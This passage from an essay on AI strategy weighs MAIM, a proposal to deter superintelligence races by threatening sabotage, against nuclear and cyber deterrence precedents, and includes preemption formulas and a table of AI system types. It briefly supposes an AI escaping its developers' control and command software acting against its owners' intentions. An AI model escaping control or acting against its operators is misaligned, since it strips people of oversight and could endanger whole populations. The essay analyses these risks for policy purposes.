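The hardest practical problem is knowing when to act. Rehman's Modern War Institute essay draws a comparison with the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test, which was conducted in secret. American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from it on paper filters, but some senior American officials still didn't want to believe that their monopoly was over. An intelligence recursion would leave no fallout, and its own developers might not agree on when it had begun.

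Abecassis adds that AI already speeds up AI research, and that it may gradually go from helping researchers to replacing them. A state could approach the red line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Capabilities can also rise after training, when engineers give a model better tools, so inspecting the training run wouldn't be enough. He also finds MAIM circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

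Hendrycks and Khoja reply that by most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their positions through continuing talks, and early acts of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

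Their example shows that a vague threat may work, but not that one would work for MAIM. Everyone would notice if the grid went dark, so only the American response is ambiguous. Under MAIM, the prohibited act is ambiguous too. A laboratory might believe it was automating routine programming while a foreign intelligence service saw a bid for world domination. Early sabotage would do little to clear up that misunderstanding, particularly if it was covert and the laboratory mistook it for a hardware fault.

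In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also questioned whether either superpower could gain a decisive lead when the two were probably only months apart, and whether a victim could tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion could turn a short lead into a long one, and that the prospect of sabotage deters a project whoever carries it out. Their point about sabotage is right for deterrence by denial, but anonymous sabotage would make it hard to show restraint or accept a rival's apology, and a third country could provoke a war by damaging both sides' projects.

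### Which part of the Cold War does MAIM copy?

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction. Neither Cold War superpower could disarm the other, so each was fairly safe as long as it didn't attack. Under MAIM, a state strikes first and has to justify the strike with intelligence about its rival's intentions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the difference into numbers. A nuclear first strike pays only if victory is worth more than

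V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage if the attempt fails, and I is the loss from attacking at all. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, victory must be worth about 122 for an attack to be worthwhile when π is 0.9, but 9,100 when π is 0.1. The paper assumes that the loser of a race to human-level AI has no comparable way to strike back, that the winner dominates it in every field, and that it is ruined too if the winner's AI escapes control. Under those assumptions, waiting offers little safety, but they may be too strong for a loser that still has nuclear submarines at sea.

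Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. They call the parallel with nuclear deterrence a teaching aid and say that critics shouldn't judge the proposal by it. They instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. This comparison answers Mazarr's logical point, but it means the long nuclear peace is not evidence for MAIM. The United States was also at war with Iran within a year of their article, so whatever caused the war, Iran is a discouraging example of using sabotage to keep the peace.

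The RAND researchers would rather protect AI projects than threaten them. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's projects, watch each other closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants them to harden and disperse their data centres and prepare society for attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want resilient AI infrastructure and defences that can keep up with an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons.

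These proposals conflict with MAIM, whose supporters warn that too much protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Many Cold War theorists wanted to protect missiles but leave cities exposed. MAIM's supporters would leave data centres exposed, like cities, so that their owners show restraint, while Mazarr would protect them, like missiles, so that their owners don't panic. A large data centre may resemble both, since it can serve millions of civilians and train a military model.

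Knowing how quickly superintelligence would arrive would largely settle this disagreement. If recursion took two weeks, a rival might have no time to notice it, let alone climb an escalation ladder. If progress came in many small steps and reached different fields at different times, as Mazarr expects, no single project would justify a war. MAIM fits best if progress is slow enough to detect and interrupt but fast enough to threaten a rival's survival. Mazarr admits that leaders who expected a sudden change might act on that belief even if it was wrong. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it to do so. A standing threat of sabotage could give China a reason to hide its work, which would make it harder for the United States to tell whether a race had begun.

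### Cyber conflict as a precedent

The tabletop exercises in which both sides kept building while sabotaging each other look more like twenty years of hacking than like the nuclear standoff. Lonergan recommends that AI scholars build on cyberspace research because cyber tools, like AI, have broad uses, involve private companies and rely on deception.

The United States tried to deter cyberattacks, with limited success. Hackers widely believed to work for China stole the records of more than 20 million people from the government's personnel office, Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election, and Russia's NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017. None of these brought a military response. In *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argued that deterrence was the wrong approach because connected networks keep opponents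 in constant contact, so a state that waits for an attack before acting leaves the initiative to others.

US Cyber Command adopted much of this reasoning in its 2018 strategy, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*. The command noted that rivals made gains through continual operations below the level of armed conflict. It responded with "persistent engagement", which meant operating all the time to find hackers in foreign networks and disrupt them before they reached American ones. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, the command reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian company that spread political propaganda.

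The decision rule shows why threats had failed. Suppose a theft of data brings the thief 1 unit of benefit, and full retaliation would do it 40 units of harm. Any chance of retaliation, q, above 2.5 per cent would deter the theft. But nobody believes that a government will start a war over stolen files, so q is close to zero, and the thief can repeat the theft a hundred times.

Persistent engagement hasn't stopped intrusions either. Russian intelligence used SolarWinds software to enter the networks of nine American federal agencies, in a breach discovered in late 2020. In 2024, American agencies said that Chinese hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. Cyber Command may have prevented many other attacks, but it keeps most of its operations secret, so outsiders can't make a fair comparison. In Lonergan's reading of the cyber record, great powers have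 struggled to deter hostile operations in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in particular circumstances.

If AI follows that pattern, states will routinely steal models, corrupt training data and probe one another's systems, and general threats of retaliation won't stop them. States may still deter a few severe acts that everyone can recognise, such as an AI-run attack that shuts down a country's hospitals. Against other attacks, they will depend on denial, which means repairing weaknesses and keeping services running. But persistent engagement would be dangerous anywhere close to nuclear forces. A rival that finds American software inside its command network can't be sure whether it is there to watch or to disable missiles, so S would fall.

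### Rivals with a different idea of deterrence

This discussion has separated deterrence from compellence and from fighting, but other governments may not. Lonergan, citing Dima Adamsky, writes that the sharp line between threatening force and using it is a Western idea. Russian thinkers see deterrence more as a continuum that spans different kinds of warfare and continues during a conflict. A Russian officer might see a limited strike as a way to restore deterrence, while an American would call the same strike a failure of deterrence.

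The Chinese term *weishe*, usually translated as "deterrence", also covers compellence. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by scholars at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, published in English in 2005, describes it as a way both to dissuade an opponent from doing something and to persuade it to do what it ought to. The parked driver and the speeding driver in Schelling's example would both be practising *weishe*.

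If Washington announced a model built "only for deterrence", a Chinese reader might reasonably take this to include forcing concessions from China, and feel no safer. If Russia then damaged an American data centre as a warning, Moscow might call this deterrence, while Washington might treat it as the start of a war. MAIM's lower steps would be especially easy to misunderstand in this way. Doctrine doesn't determine what leaders do in a crisis, and American practice also mixes the concepts, as the "dynamic pressure" of Project Grant suggests. But a government that wants to reassure a rival should describe particular acts, such as keeping AI agents out of nuclear command networks, because the rival may find the word "deterrence" less reassuring than the government intends.

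### What carries over, and to which systems

| System | Nuclear reasoning that fits | Where it stops fitting |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear warning and command | Nearly all of it, especially on false alarms and time to decide | The software itself may behave in ways that its owners didn't intend |
| Software that finds missiles and submarines | The need for a second strike, and the fear of surprise attack | A rival can't count improvements in software |
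| Conventional targeting and planning | Denial, together with a promise not to attack a rival that holds back | Mutual destruction, unless the war could become nuclear |
| Cyber agents | Punishment for severe attacks with a known source | Any line drawn at first use |
| Logistics, translation and office work | Very little | These tools help a state to deter and to fight alike |
| Projects to build superintelligence | The fear of being overtaken, and the danger of striking too early | Retaliation, if a winner really could disarm everyone else |

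The last row also has a lesson from nuclear diplomacy that applies even if models are nothing like bombs. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable. China's leaders could be just as suspicious of Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies that keeps its lead in AI and shares the benefits, however generous those benefits are.

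A government might use the same general-purpose model in every row of the table, so a rival would learn very little from a promise about "the model". The government could more usefully say which systems the model is connected to, what each system may do without a person's approval, and which of the rival's forces it will leave alone.
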